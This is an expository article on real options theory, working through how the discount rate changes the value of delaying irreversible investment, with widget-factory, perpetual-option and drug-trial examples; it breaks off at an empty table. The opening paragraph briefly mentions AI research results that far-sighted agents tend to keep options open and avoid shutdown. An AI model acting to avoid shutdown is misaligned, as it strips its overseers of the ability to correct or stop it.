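# Real Options and Patience: How the Discount Rate Changes the Value of Keeping Choices Open

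## The freedom to wait: a factory that can be built now or next year

Real options theory is a branch of economics and finance that puts a value on the freedom to postpone an irreversible choice. A firm with the right to open a mine has this freedom, and so does a government deciding whether to dam a valley. Acting now gives up the chance to act later with better information, and economists count that lost chance as a cost of acting. A common summary of the field is that the freedom to wait is worth more when discount rates are low, i.e. when people give future payoffs nearly as much weight as present ones. Artificial intelligence researchers have proved similar-sounding results about models in which agents that put a high weight on the future tend to keep many possible futures open and to avoid shutdown. How well the economic summary holds depends on which quantity one measures and on what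 stays the same when the rate changes. A small example with one factory shows this.

The idea of pricing this freedom has several origins. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), argued that a society unsure of the worth of a natural area should be slower to develop it, even if it is neutral toward risk, because it may learn more by waiting. They named the gain from learning quasi-option value. Claude Henry, a French economist, reached a similar result the same year. In 1977 Stewart Myers of MIT described a firm's future investment opportunities as options and coined the term "real options", real because the firm would acquire a plant or a mine rather than a share. In 1986 Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out when to use an investment option that never expires. Roche (2005), in *Debt Financing Irreversible Investment*,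 places their model in a line of work that goes back to Dale Jorgenson and to Arrow in the 1960s. The standard textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 2019), first came out in 1994.

### Discounting, irreversibility and net present value

A discount rate, written r, is the yearly percentage by which a person or firm marks down a future payoff to compare it with one today. At a rate of 10%, a payment of 110 next year is worth 100 now. The discount factor, written γ, expresses the same attitude as a weight on a payoff one step ahead:

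γ = 1/(1 + r)

The discount factor is 1/1.10 = 0.909 at a discount rate of 10%, 0.952 at 5% and 0.990 at 1%. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of 11.1%. Economists mostly use the rate, where a low number means patience, while AI researchers mostly use the factor, where patience means a number close to 1.

Small differences in the discount rate compound. A payment of 100 due in thirty years is worth about 6 today at 10%, 23 at 5% and 74 at 1%. An income of x a year forever, starting next year, is worth x/r today, because x/r in the bank at rate r would pay x in interest every year.

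A choice is irreversible if nobody can recover its cost or undo its effects. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant. It can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, the plant loses its value to every possible buyer at once, and the owner cannot recover the money by selling it. Office computers and cars have many possible users, but they also resell for well below their original price.

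A project's net present value is the discounted sum of its expected payoffs minus its cost, if the firm undertakes it now. Business schools teach managers to go ahead when this number is positive. Pindyck objects that the rule fails when the investment is irreversible and the firm could also make it later. The firm is then choosing between today and several later dates, and a positive net present value today does not mean that today is the best date to invest.

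### Building now against building next year

The usual teaching example comes from the second chapter of Dixit and Pindyck's book. Siddiqui works through it in detail in *TIØ 1*, a set of lecture slides on investment in energy markets. A firm can build a widget factory for 1,600. Construction is instant, running costs are zero, and the factory makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there permanently. The discount rate is 10%, the risk-free interest rate, which is appropriate if the firm's owners can spread the price risk over many other holdings.

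If the firm builds now, it pays 1,600, sells one widget for 200 and expects an average price of 200 in every later year. The later income is worth 200/0.10 = 2,000 today. The net present value is −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600, so under the textbook rule the firm should build.

Suppose the firm waits a year. If the price has gone up, a factory is worth 300 + 300/0.10 = 3,300, and the firm builds it and gains 1,700. If the price has gone down, a factory is worth only 1,100, and the firm doesn't build. The expected gain is half of 1,700, or 850, which is worth 850/1.10 = 773 today. That is 173 more than the firm would gain by building now, although building now is also profitable. Siddiqui also calculates that a firm able to wait would be as well off with a factory cost of 1,980 as a firm that must build now or never for 1,600.

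Both of Pindyck's conditions matter here. A firm with a now-or-never offer should build, because building is worth 600 and it would otherwise get nothing. So should a firm whose patent is about to expire, or one that expects a rival to enter a market with room for only one producer. A firm that could resell the factory next year for the full 1,600 should also build now. It would collect this year's 200 and sell the factory if the news is bad, which makes building now worth 827.

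This result doesn't depend on the firm disliking risk. The firm could sell 11 widgets in advance on a futures market at 200 each, which would make its position next year worth 2,200 whether the price rose or fell. Building now would still be worth 600, and waiting would still be worth more.

Economists use the word "option" literally here, because the firm's right to buy a factory for 1,600 is like a call option on a share, which gives its holder the right, without the duty, to buy the share at a set price. The methods that traders use to price call options give the same 773. Let F be the value today of the right to build. Suppose the firm holds that right and also sells 8.5 borrowed widgets at 200, so that its position today is worth F − 1,700. If the price goes to 300, the right is worth 1,700 and the firm owes widgets worth 2,550. If the price goes to 100, the right is worthless and the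 firm owes widgets worth 850. The position is worth −850 in both cases, so it carries no risk and must earn the safe rate of 10%. The lender of the widgets charges 170 for the year, because the widget price is not expected to rise and the lender wants a 10% return on 1,700. That gives −850 − 170 = 1.10 × (F − 1,700), and so F = 773.

### Why only the bad news counts

A rule from *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) helps explain where the 173 comes from. An investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

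Delaying the factory by a year costs the firm 200 in lost sales, but paying the 1,600 a year later saves it 1,600 − 1,600/1.10 = 145, so the net cost of delay is 55. Building now is a mistake if the price falls, because in today's money the firm then has an income worth 1,000 (100 a year) from a factory that would have cost 1,455 if it had waited. This loss of 455 has a probability of one half, so the expected loss is 227. Subtracting the 55 leaves the premium of 173, up to rounding.

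That calculation does not use the good price of 300. If the good price were 1,000, building now would be worth 4,100 and waiting 4,273, and the difference would still be 173. When the price rises, the firm ends up with a factory under either plan, so the size of the rise does not affect the choice between them. In the published version of his paper, Bernanke (1983) called this the "bad news principle of irreversible investment".

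Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, proved a version of the principle for profits that move up or down in every period. In his account, the firm weighs the profit it would give up by waiting against the fall in the present value of the cost, and profits above the entry point cancel out. A regulator can therefore cap profits above that point without changing when firms invest, even though the cap makes the investment less valuable. *Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders* provides some laboratory support. In its experiments, the choices of students and professional traders were broadly in line with the options model, including its prediction that only the downside matters.

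### Option value, waiting premium and trigger

Good news greatly affects what the opportunity is worth, but not whether the firm should wait. If the good price is 1,000, the right to build is worth 4,273 instead of 773. Much confusion about discount rates comes from mixing up such quantities, and three of them need separate names.

The option value is the full value of holding the right to choose now or later. In the example it is 773, the most that anyone should pay for the right to build. The waiting premium is the option value minus the value of the better of acting now and never acting, here 773 − 600 = 173. Pindyck's own version of the factory is half the size, with a cost of 800 and prices of 100, 150 and 50. Its option value is 386 and its premium, which he calls the value of the flexibility, is 86.

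The trigger is the level at which the firm should stop waiting and build. Siddiqui finds it by varying today's price and assuming that next year's will be 50% higher or 50% lower. Below a price of 97 the firm should never build, between 97 and 249 it should wait, and above 249 it should build at once. If the price is instead held at 200 and the cost varies, building now is best when the factory costs less than 1,283. A firm above its trigger may hold a very valuable option with no waiting premium. At a price of 300, building now is worth 1,700 and waiting only about 1,523.

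With a 10% rate, Siddiqui's formula for the trigger price is

P\* = (I/11) × [0.1 + (1 − q)] / [0.1 + (1 − q)(1 − d)]

where I is the cost, q the probability of a rise and d the proportion by which the price drops after bad news. The size of the rise is missing from it, as the bad news principle requires. If the possible move is 75% in either direction instead of 50%, the trigger goes from 249 to 388, entirely because of the deeper fall. If the price can move again in the second year, so that there is more to learn, the trigger goes to 301. Uncertainty about the cost can also make waiting worthwhile. With a steady price of 200 and a cost that will either rise to 2,400 or drop to 800, building now is worth 600 and waiting 636.

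### The same factory at other discount rates

Siddiqui keeps the discount rate at 10% for the factory with the uncertain price. The figures below are new calculations based on his example, with the same cost and prices.

At a 5% discount rate, building now is worth −1,600 + 200 + 200/0.05 = 2,600. A firm that waits and sees the price rise gains 300 + 6,000 − 1,600 = 4,700. If the price falls, it still gains 100 + 2,000 − 1,600 = 500, so it builds in that case too. The average of the two is 2,600, worth 2,476 today. Waiting loses the firm 124, which is the 200 in lost sales less the 76 saved by paying later. Waiting doesn't help the firm avoid a bad investment, because at this rate even an income of 100 a year is worth more than the factory costs.

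The table repeats the calculation for other discount rates. The trigger price is again based on a move of 50% up or down. The hurdle multiple is the ratio of value to cost that a project must reach before committing is best.

| Discount rate | Build now | Wait, then choose | Option value | Waiting premium | Trigger price | Hurdle multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,600 | 2,476 | 2,600 | 0 | 140 | 1.83 |
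| 8% | 1,100 | 1,134 | 1,134 | 34 | 208 | 1.76 |
| 10% | 600 | 773 | 773 | 173 | 249 | 1.71 |
| 14.3% | 0 | 350 | 350 | 350 | 327 | 1.64 |
| 20% | −400 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 415 | 1.56 |
| 25% | −600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 480 | 1.50 |

As the discount rate increases, the waiting premium rises and then falls. When the rate is high enough that a firm that waits would build only if the price rises, waiting is worth 150/r − 800/(1 + r) and building now is worth 200/r − 1,400. The two are equal when 28r² + 11r − 1 = 0, or at a rate of about 7.6%. Below that rate the premium is zero. Between 6.7% and 7.6%, a firm that had waited would not build after a fall in price, but the loss it avoids is too small to make up for a year without sales. Above 7.6%, the premium grows at first because a higher rate reduces the value of a bad factory's future income, while a firm that builds today still pays 1,600, so it loses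 more if the price falls. Paying a year later also saves more.

At a discount rate of one seventh, or 14.3%, building now is worth nothing and the premium peaks at 350. At higher rates, building now would lose money, so the alternative to waiting is to abandon the project. The premium then equals the value of waiting, which falls as the rate rises because the factory is worth less even in the good outcome. It reaches zero at 150/650, or 23.1%, where even a price of 300 only just covers the cost.

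The other columns do not move with the premium. As the discount rate rises, the option value falls from 2,600 to nothing, because a factory that pays out over many years is worth less to an impatient owner. The trigger price rises, but largely because any factory needs a higher income to cover its cost at a higher rate. The hurdle multiple removes that effect, and it falls from 1.83 to 1.50. A firm that waits gives up this year's income, which is a larger share of the factory's value at a high rate (one part in 6 at 20%, compared with one part in 21 at 5%). McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, used a model where cash flows change continuously and also found that a higher discount rate on the project lowers the value it must reach before the firm should invest.

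So the claim that low rates favour waiting is right about this factory's option value and hurdle multiple, but wrong about its waiting premium at every rate below 14.3%. A patient firm should build this factory now.

Bernanke, though, wrote in 1980 that people who discount the future less are more likely to give up present consumption for more information, and this is true in his example. Investors in an oil-importing country choose between energy-hungry and energy-saving machines without knowing whether a cartel of energy exporters will last. With an even chance that the cartel survives another year and a discount factor of 0.9, they wait if the energy-saving machines yield less than 0.82 of what the energy-hungry ones do without the cartel, and the energy-hungry ones yield less than 0.82 of what the energy-saving ones do while it lasts. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cut-off rises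 to about 0.90, so more patient investors wait in more cases. Investors who choose the wrong machine lose output every year forever, however patient they are, because they could have had the right one for the same resources. The widget firm instead chooses between one factory and money in the bank at rate r, and a lower r makes the bank less attractive.

The table compares discount rates that the firm knows in advance. Uncertainty about the future rate adds a reason to wait. In Siddiqui's example, a factory costs 2,000 and brings in a guaranteed 200 a year. At a steady 10%, the firm should build now, for a gain of 200 against 182 from waiting. If next year's rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, building now is worth 806 and waiting is worth 1,000, because a firm that waits can choose to build only if the rate drops.

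Pindyck reached the opposite conclusion to the one in the hurdle column. In a model where the income lost by waiting stays a fixed share of the project's value, he found that a higher interest rate raises both the value of the option and the trigger, because it reduces the present value of a cost paid later without changing the payoff. In that model, a low rate makes firms wait less. McDonald's model includes both effects because it separates the rate on safe money from the rate on the project. Raising the safe rate favours delay, while raising the project rate lowers the trigger. The common summary doesn't specify which rate is low. It also doesn't specify whether the yearly income stays fixed as that rate falls, as in the table, or whether the share of the project's value that the firm loses with each year of delay does.

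## An investment that can be put off indefinitely

The firm with the widget factory faced one year of uncertainty, after which the price stayed fixed. In most industries new information keeps arriving, and a firm that has waited a year can wait another. The standard model of this situation comes from McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), and Dixit and Pindyck built much of their textbook on it. Pindyck and McDonald drew their opposite conclusions about interest rates from versions of this model, so it can help show where their reasoning differs.

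### A project whose value keeps moving

A firm holds a right, with no expiry date, to undertake a project for a fixed cost I that it can never recover. Let V be what the finished project would be worth today, i.e. the present value of the cash it should bring in. The firm knows V now but not where V will go. Dixit and Pindyck assume that V follows a geometric Brownian motion, a path on which the percentage change over any short interval is a steady trend plus a random shock:

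dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the value's expected yearly growth rate, σ is its volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change), and dz is a random shock that averages zero. If a project is worth 100 today and has no trend and a volatility of 20%, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that it will be worth between 80 and 120 in a year.

Because the right to invest never expires, the date does not affect the decision. A firm that would wait if the project were worth 150 today would also wait if it were worth 150 ten years from now. The best plan is therefore to choose one threshold, V\*, and invest the first time the project's value reaches it.

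The discount rate r has to be higher than α, the growth rate of the project's value, or the firm would gain from every postponement and never build. The difference, δ = r − α, is the payout rate. A project that earns a cash flow of x a year, growing at α, is worth x/(r − α), or x/δ, so the payout rate is the year's cash flow as a share of the project's value. The firm goes without that cash until it builds.

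### Where the hurdle comes from

A higher target V\* brings a larger gain, but the firm has to wait longer for it and may never reach it. To weigh these effects, suppose that someone promises to pay 1 on the day the project's value first reaches V\*. The promise is worth (V/V\*)^β today, where β depends on r, α and σ. It is worth 1 when V equals V\*, and less the further V is below V\*.

The holder of the promise receives no income before that day, so its value must rise at the rate r on average. The trend in V makes V^β grow at the rate αβ. Volatility adds ½σ²β(β − 1), because a power above 1 gains more from a rise than it loses from an equal fall. If β is 2 and a value of 100 moves to either 120 or 80, its square moves from 10,000 to either 14,400 or 6,400. The average of those is 10,400, which is 4% more, and ½σ²β(β − 1) with a volatility of 20% is also 4%. Setting the total growth equal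 to r gives the equation at the centre of the model (the textbook writes ρ for r):

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − r = 0

This quadratic has one negative root and one root above 1. The negative root would make the promise most valuable when the project was nearly worthless, so β is the root above 1:

β = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

Before it invests, the firm's right is worth the gain at the target multiplied by the value of the promise, or (V\* − I) × (V/V\*)^β. Raising the target by 1% cuts the second part by about β%, and it raises the gain by V\*/(V\* − I) per cent. The firm should keep raising the target until these are equal, which happens at

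V\* = I × β/(β − 1)

The hurdle multiple is β/(β − 1). For a project with no trend, a volatility of 20% and a discount rate of 4%, the quadratic is 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β is 2. The multiple is then also 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the cost is 100 and the target is 150, moving the target up by 1% raises the gain from 50 to 51.5, or 3%, and lowers the value of the promise by only 2%. At a target of 200, both changes are 2%.

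Saphores, in *Barriers and Optimal Investment Rules*, favours this way of deriving the rule because it needs only elementary steps. The textbook method requires the curve for the option's value to meet the line for the project's net value at the same slope. He notes that most economists find the theory behind this condition hard to follow. Both methods give the same multiple.

In this model, a good rule of thumb is to invest once the project is worth twice its cost. In a working paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) showed that the hurdle is exactly 2 whenever the project's value has no trend and the discount rate equals the square of the volatility. In those cases, the right to invest in a project worth only its cost is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost. Even if the project's value falls by 5% a year on average, that right is still worth 6 cents per dollar at a discount rate of 2% and a volatility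 of about 14%.

### Lower rates when growth stays the same

The figures that follow apply the formula to a project with a volatility of 20%, which McDonald and Siegel give as the volatility of the stock market. In the first set, the project's value has no trend, regardless of the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Growth | Payout rate | β | Hurdle multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0% | 8% | 2.56 | 1.64 |
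| 4% | 0% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 1.62 | 2.62 |

A lower rate raises the hurdle. As with the factory, a year's delay loses a smaller share of the project's value at a low rate, here 2% instead of 8%. The chance of reaching a distant target also loses less value to discounting, which is why β is smaller. McDonald and Siegel found the same pattern at a volatility of about 14%, where cutting the rate from 5% to 2% raises the hurdle from 1.56 to 2.00.

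The right to invest also gains value as the discount rate falls. If the project is worth 100 today, the same as its cost, the right is worth 18 at a rate of 8%, 25 at 4% and 34 at 2%. Investing at once would gain nothing, so the right's whole value is waiting premium. For a project of given value, a lower rate therefore raises the option value, the waiting premium and the hurdle, and the common summary of the field is correct on all three points.

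### Lower rates when the payout rate stays the same

If the payout rate stays at 4%, the project's expected growth has to change by as much as the discount rate does, because the payout rate is the discount rate minus expected growth.

| Discount rate | Growth | Payout rate | β | Hurdle multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 4% | 1.56 | 2.78 |
| 4% | 0% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2% | −2% | 4% | 2.41 | 1.71 |

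Here a lower discount rate reduces both the hurdle and the value of the right to invest. For a project worth exactly its cost of 100, that right is worth 36 at a rate of 8%, 25 at 4% and 19 at 2%. Both fall because a year's delay costs 4% of the project's value at every rate, while the interest saved by paying later shrinks as the rate falls.

Traders use this second assumption to value call options. Someone who holds a call instead of the share misses the dividends, which correspond to the payout rate, but earns interest on the money set aside to buy the share. Textbooks usually raise the interest rate and hold the dividend yield fixed. Investors must then expect the share price to rise faster, because otherwise the share would return less than money in the bank. The call therefore becomes more valuable when rates go up, and its holder should wait for a higher price before buying the share.

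McDonald and Siegel pointed out that the formula for the right to invest is the same as the formula for a never-expiring call on a share that pays dividends. When they varied the interest rate, they let the payout rate change with it. They considered this more natural, because a fixed payout rate would require the project's growth to rise whenever interest rates did. Pindyck kept the payout rate fixed in his model, in which a low interest rate shortens the wait before investing.

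There is another way to read the fixed-payout figures, which does not require the project's growth to change. Investors who dislike risk demand more from a risky project than from a safe loan. The payout rate is then the return they require on the project minus its growth, and the quadratic becomes

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

where r is the safe rate only. Suppose that investors require 9% on a project that grows at 5%, and that the safe rate drops from 8% to 2% while they go on requiring 9%. The payout rate stays at 4%, so the hurdle drops from 2.78 to 1.71. This is the effect that McDonald separated from a change in the project's own rate.

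### The cash flow at which the firm invests

A hurdle multiple measures the project by its value, and its value depends on the discount rate. Managers more often know what a project would earn. To find the cash flow at which the firm should invest, multiply V\* by the payout rate:

x\* = (r − α) × I × β/(β − 1)

The quadratic makes this simpler. It can be rearranged to r − α = (β − 1)(½σ²β + α), and then the β − 1 cancels:

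x\* = β(½σ²β + α) × I

With no trend, this is ½σ²β² times the cost. For a cost of 100, a volatility of 20% and a discount rate of 8%, it is 0.02 × 6.56 × 100 = 13.1 a year.

When the project's value reaches the trigger V\*, the cash the firm would give up by waiting a little longer equals what it would gain. That gain is the interest on the investment cost plus the benefit of seeing how the project's value moves before committing, which equals ½σ²β(β − 1)(V\* − I) a year.

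| Discount rate | Trigger, growth 0% | Interest + news | Trigger, payout 4% | Interest + news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 13.1 | 8.0 + 5.1 | 11.1 | 8.0 + 3.1 |
| 4% | 8.0 | 4.0 + 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 + 4.0 |
| 2% | 5.2 | 2.0 + 3.2 | 6.8 | 2.0 + 4.8 |

A lower discount rate lowers the trigger under both assumptions, even the one under which it raises the hurdle. For example, a project with no trend earns 6 a year and costs 100. At a discount rate of 8% the project is worth 75 and the hurdle is 164, and at 4% it is worth 150 and the hurdle is 200, so the firm waits in both cases. At 2% the project is worth 300 and the hurdle is 262, so the firm invests. It invests at 2% but not at 8% because the lower rate multiplies the project's value by 4 and the hurdle by only 1.6.

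When growth is fixed, a lower discount rate reduces the cash flow needed to justify investing, at every volatility and growth rate the model allows. A lower rate always gives a smaller β, and a smaller β always gives a smaller β(½σ²β + α), which is the required annual cash flow per unit of cost. The required project value can still be very high. At a discount rate of 0.5%, a firm should wait until a trendless project is worth 5.8 times its cost, but an annual cash flow of 2.9% of the cost is enough to make it worth that much.

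Thijssen (2006), in *A Stochastic Discount Factor Approach to Investment under Uncertainty*, describes the same two opposing effects in a model where the discount factor can fluctuate at random. A higher discount rate makes a given cash flow worth less, which raises the trigger, but it also makes waiting worth less, which lowers the trigger. The first effect was larger in all the cases he computed. Chetty (2004), in *Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment*, treats the different case of firms that learn while they wait.

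As with the factory, the waiting premium rises and then falls as the discount rate drops. Consider a trendless project that costs 100 and earns 4 a year. At a rate of 8%, the project is worth 50, the firm is far from investing, and the premium is 3. At 4%, the project is worth exactly its cost and the premium is 25. At 2%, the project is worth 200 and the premium is 5. At 1%, the annual earnings needed to trigger investment fall to 3.7, below the project's 4, so the firm invests at once and the premium is zero.

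In this model, "a low rate makes firms wait" can mean that firms require a larger surplus of value over cost before investing, or that they invest later. These two meanings can conflict. Under fixed growth, a patient firm requires a larger surplus but invests at a lower cash flow, because it places a higher value on the same income. It therefore invests earlier, even though it turns down projects worth twice what they cost.

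### How long the firm waits

A trigger that is further away doesn't always take longer to reach. In *Real options and the perverse effect of interest rates on investment timing*, Gutiérrez (2021) finds that a higher interest rate can either lengthen or shorten the expected time until investment, depending on which quantity the model follows, such as the project's value or its cash flow, and on which parameters stay fixed.

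For the trendless project, the probability of ever investing is a more useful measure than the average wait, which is infinite. With a volatility of 20%, the average wait is finite only if the project grows by more than ½σ², or 2% a year, because at slower growth some paths never reach the trigger. The trendless project eventually either reaches its trigger or falls close to zero. Because it has no trend, its average outcome must equal its starting level, so the probability of reaching the trigger is the starting level divided by the trigger.

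If the project earns 4 a year now and costs 100, that probability is 30% at a discount rate of 8%, 50% at 4% and 76% at 2%, so low rates make investment more likely. If instead the project is worth 100 now at each rate, the same firm following the same rule has a probability of 61% at 8%, 50% at 4% and 38% at 2%, so low rates make investment less likely. But keeping the value at 100 while the rate falls from 8% to 2% means assuming that the project's income has dropped from 8 a year to 2, which a cut in interest rates would not normally cause. The calculation with a fixed income is therefore the better guide to what a rate cut does.

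According to Gutiérrez, the results become robust once the payout rate is treated as fixed, and he derives new conditions under which a higher interest rate speeds up irreversible investment. It does so in particular when the project is far from its trigger. The model's formula for the expected wait makes the reason visible:

expected time = ln(V\*/V) / (α − ½σ²)

With a payout rate of 4% and a discount rate of 8%, the project grows at 4% a year, and the hurdle is 278 if the project costs 100. At a discount rate of 10%, growth is 6% and the hurdle is 322. A project worth 100 today takes 51 years on average to reach the hurdle at the lower discount rate and 29 years at the higher one, because the faster growth outweighs the higher hurdle. A project worth 270 takes about a year and a half at the lower rate and four and a half years at the higher one. The higher rate shortens the average wait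 for projects worth less than about 240 and lengthens it for those worth more.

Volatility also matters. Gutiérrez concludes that a rise in interest rates tends to encourage investment in high-tech sectors and discourage it in mature ones, and that his results hold even if firms can reverse their investments at no cost. These results come from the standard model, not from observing firms, and they rely on the assumption that made higher rates bring faster growth in the example above. A high-tech firm whose sales do not grow faster when the central bank raises rates would have no reason to invest sooner.

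### Interest rates that drift

All these calculations assume that the discount rate never changes. Dixit and Pindyck defended that assumption by arguing that interest rates are usually steadier than a project's revenues. Alvarez and Koskela (2002), in *Irreversible Investment Under Interest Rate Variability*, reply that it is questionable for projects that take a long time to plan and carry out, because interest rates vary a good deal and tend to return to a long-run level.

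The first case has no randomness. The project's value grows at a steady rate α of 1% a year, and the interest rate r moves smoothly towards a long-run level of 3%. A firm that assumes today's rate is permanent invests when the project is worth r/(r − α) times its cost, which is 1.25 at a rate of 5% and 3 at a rate of 1.5%. Because growth is fixed, the lower rate again gives the higher hurdle. The correct hurdle depends on how quickly the rate moves. In the table, a speed of zero means today's rate lasts forever.

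| Speed of drift | Rate now 5%: hurdle | Years until investing | Rate now 1.5%: hurdle | Years until investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 92 | 3.00 | 179 |
| 0.5% | 1.34 | 98 | 2.00 | 139 |
| 1% | 1.40 | 103 | 1.75 | 125 |
| 5% | 1.50 | 110 | 1.50 | 110 |

A firm that ignores the drift in the discount rate invests too early when today's rate is above its long-run level and too late, by almost seventy years in the extreme case, when it is below. When the rate moves fastest toward that level, the two starting points give nearly the same answer, because the rate gets there long before the firm invests. The hurdle for a permanent 3% rate is 1.50. The century-long waits result from slow growth and a project initially worth much less than it costs, so the comparisons between rows mean more than the dates.

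This is an important qualification to the claim about patience. A permanently low rate can raise the hurdle a great deal, but a low rate that everyone expects to go back up raises it much less, because the firm would discount future payoffs more heavily in the years when it planned to wait.

Alvarez and Koskela next make the interest rate random, and then the project's revenues too. As long as growth stays below the long-run interest rate, uncertainty about the rate makes the right to invest more valuable and delays investment, and a more volatile rate delays it further. A firm that can wait benefits from the rate's volatility, as in Siddiqui's factory example. Uncertain revenues strengthen the effect. Alvarez and Koskela prove the direction of these effects but not their size, because models with a random rate seldom have an explicit solution.

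Dias and Shackleton studied a related problem in which interest rates fluctuate and revert to a mean. They found that the reversion tends to widen the range of rates over which firms leave things as they are. Dixit and Pindyck had suggested that a government wanting more investment might do better to keep interest rates stable than to keep them low. These papers support keeping rates stable, but they are theoretical and do not compare that policy with keeping rates low.

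### Matching the assumption to the project

The assumption of fixed growth suits a project whose income depends on customers rather than on financial markets. One of McDonald and Siegel's examples is a monopolist with a patent or a trade secret, whose profits grow with demand for the product. A toll bridge or a regulated water company would also fit. If the interest rate falls and demand is unaffected, the project becomes more valuable and its cash flow becomes a smaller share of that value, as in the zero-growth figures. But if rates are low because the whole economy is expected to grow more slowly, demand for the product will probably grow more slowly too, and the payout rate may hardly change.

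A fixed payout rate is the natural assumption for an option on a share, and a reasonable one for a copper or oil deposit. The income an owner forgoes by not having the copper on hand depends on conditions in the copper market, and investors will expect the price to rise by enough to make up the rest of their return. The assumption also fits a firm whose shareholders still demand the same return on risky projects after the safe rate has fallen.

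For some projects the discount rate hardly matters. A firm in a competitive industry may have a lead that rivals will erode, so the value of its opportunity is shrinking. McDonald and Siegel calculated that if the value falls by 5% a year, at a volatility of about 14%, the hurdle is 1.20 at a discount rate of 2% and 1.17 at 5%. If it falls by 25% a year, the hurdle is 1.04 at both rates. Such a firm should stay close to the net-present-value rule however patient it is.

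An innovator without a patent risks a rival product suddenly making its own worthless. In the model, a yearly chance of this has the same effect on the hurdle as adding that percentage to the discount rate. At a 4% discount rate, a 4% yearly chance lowers the hurdle for a trendless project from 2.00 to 1.64. McDonald and Siegel note that Robert Merton found the opposite for shares in 1976, when he showed that a chance of ruin makes a call option more valuable. The results differ for the same reason as before, which is that a share that may become worthless has to grow faster in the meantime or nobody would hold it.

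When the cost of the project also changes over time, as it does with inflation, the firm should compare the project's value with its current cost. The growth rate of the ratio of value to cost then replaces α in the quadratic, and the discount rate minus the growth rate of the cost replaces r. If inflation raises both value and cost by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%, the firm should act as it would with no inflation and a discount rate of 2%, and use a hurdle of 2.62 instead of 2.00. If a central bank lowers both inflation and interest rates by two points, the hurdle does not change. The firm becomes more patient in the model's sense only if the discount rate net of inflation falls.

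Land in a growing city fits neither assumption well, because rents there can grow quickly for years and then slow down. Lange and Teulings (2021), in *Irreversible investment under predictable growth*, model an investor who chooses when to build on a vacant plot and how large to build. Rapid rent growth makes a large building attractive, but today's rents would not cover the cost of the capital tied up in it, and a small building would be hard to replace later. They find that if growth is high enough, the investor should wait however much rent the plot could earn now, so no trigger exists until growth slows. This holds even if the investor can predict the growth exactly. If the size of the building is fixed in advance, the usual trigger applies.

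Many real opportunities also expire, as a patent does after a set number of years, and a right with an end date is worth less than the same right without one. McDonald and Siegel could not give a formula for rights that expire because the trigger changes as the deadline approaches. It has to be computed backwards, step by step, from the last day, when any project worth more than its cost is worth undertaking.

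## Firms that learn while they wait, and how real investment responds to interest rates

In the standard model, a firm always knows what its project would be worth today, and it waits because that value may change. A firm may also wait in order to learn. A drug company that doesn't know whether its new drug will sell can find out more by running a trial before it builds a plant. Chetty studied how interest rates affect such firms in a 2004 working paper, published in 2007 as *Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment*. He found that a higher interest rate raises their total investment when rates are low and reduces it when rates are high, contrary to the usual view that lower rates always increase investment.

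### A plant that depends on a trial

The company can build the plant today at a cost C that it can never recover. Revenue arrives one period later. It is R₁, more than the cost, if demand for the drug is strong, and R₀, less than the cost, if demand is weak. The company puts a probability p on strong demand. Building now is worth

V(now) = [pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀]/(1 + r) − C

The company can also wait one period, watch a signal such as the result of a trial, revise p, and then build the plant or drop the drug. Let a be the probability that it builds after the trial if demand is strong, and b the probability that it builds if demand is weak. Waiting is worth

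V(wait) = {pa[R₁/(1 + r) − C] + (1 − p)b[R₀/(1 + r) − C]}/(1 + r)

A perfect trial has a = 1 and b = 0. Waiting for a noisy one helps only because b is below 1, which makes the company less likely to build a plant for a bad drug and lose money. But waiting also delays all the profit by a period, and if a is below 1, the company sometimes drops a good drug.

Chetty turns this comparison into a rule that the company should build now if V(now) is positive and the interest rate is higher than g, the percentage by which its expected profit would grow over a period of waiting. Economists use the same rule to decide when to cut down a tree, which should stand as long as it grows faster than money in the bank. Here the expected profit grows because the company learns while it waits.

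In Chetty's example, an investment costs 100 and brings in revenue of 140 if demand is strong or 80 if it is weak. The following values are new calculations from his formulas, assuming that a company is 95% sure of strong demand and that the trial is perfectly accurate.

| Interest rate | Build now | Wait | Growth in profit from waiting (g) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 | 34.7 | 3.1% | Wait |
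| 10% | 24.5 | 23.6 | 5.6% | Build now |
| 30% | 5.4 | 5.6 | 36% | Wait |

The company builds at once only if the rate is between about 3.5% and 28.5%. At 2%, a period's delay costs so little that it is worth waiting to rule out even a 5% chance of failure. At 10%, the delay costs more than the information is worth. At 30%, the expected profit from building now is so small that it is worth waiting to avoid a possible loss.

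A patient drug company should therefore wait, but the patient widget firm should build at once. The widget firm loses 200 in sales for every year it waits, whatever the interest rate. The drug company's plant runs for the same number of periods whenever it opens, so waiting only postpones its revenue, which costs nothing when the interest rate is zero.

### Adding up many firms

Chetty then considers an economy of many companies that differ in confidence. Suppose their values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and they all have the costs and revenues above. The trial measures demand, which averages 15 for a good drug and 10 for a bad one, plus a random error. The table shows the share of companies that build at once, again calculated from his formulas.

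| Interest rate | Nothing to learn | Noisy trial (error 16) | Clearer trial (error 4) | Perfect trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
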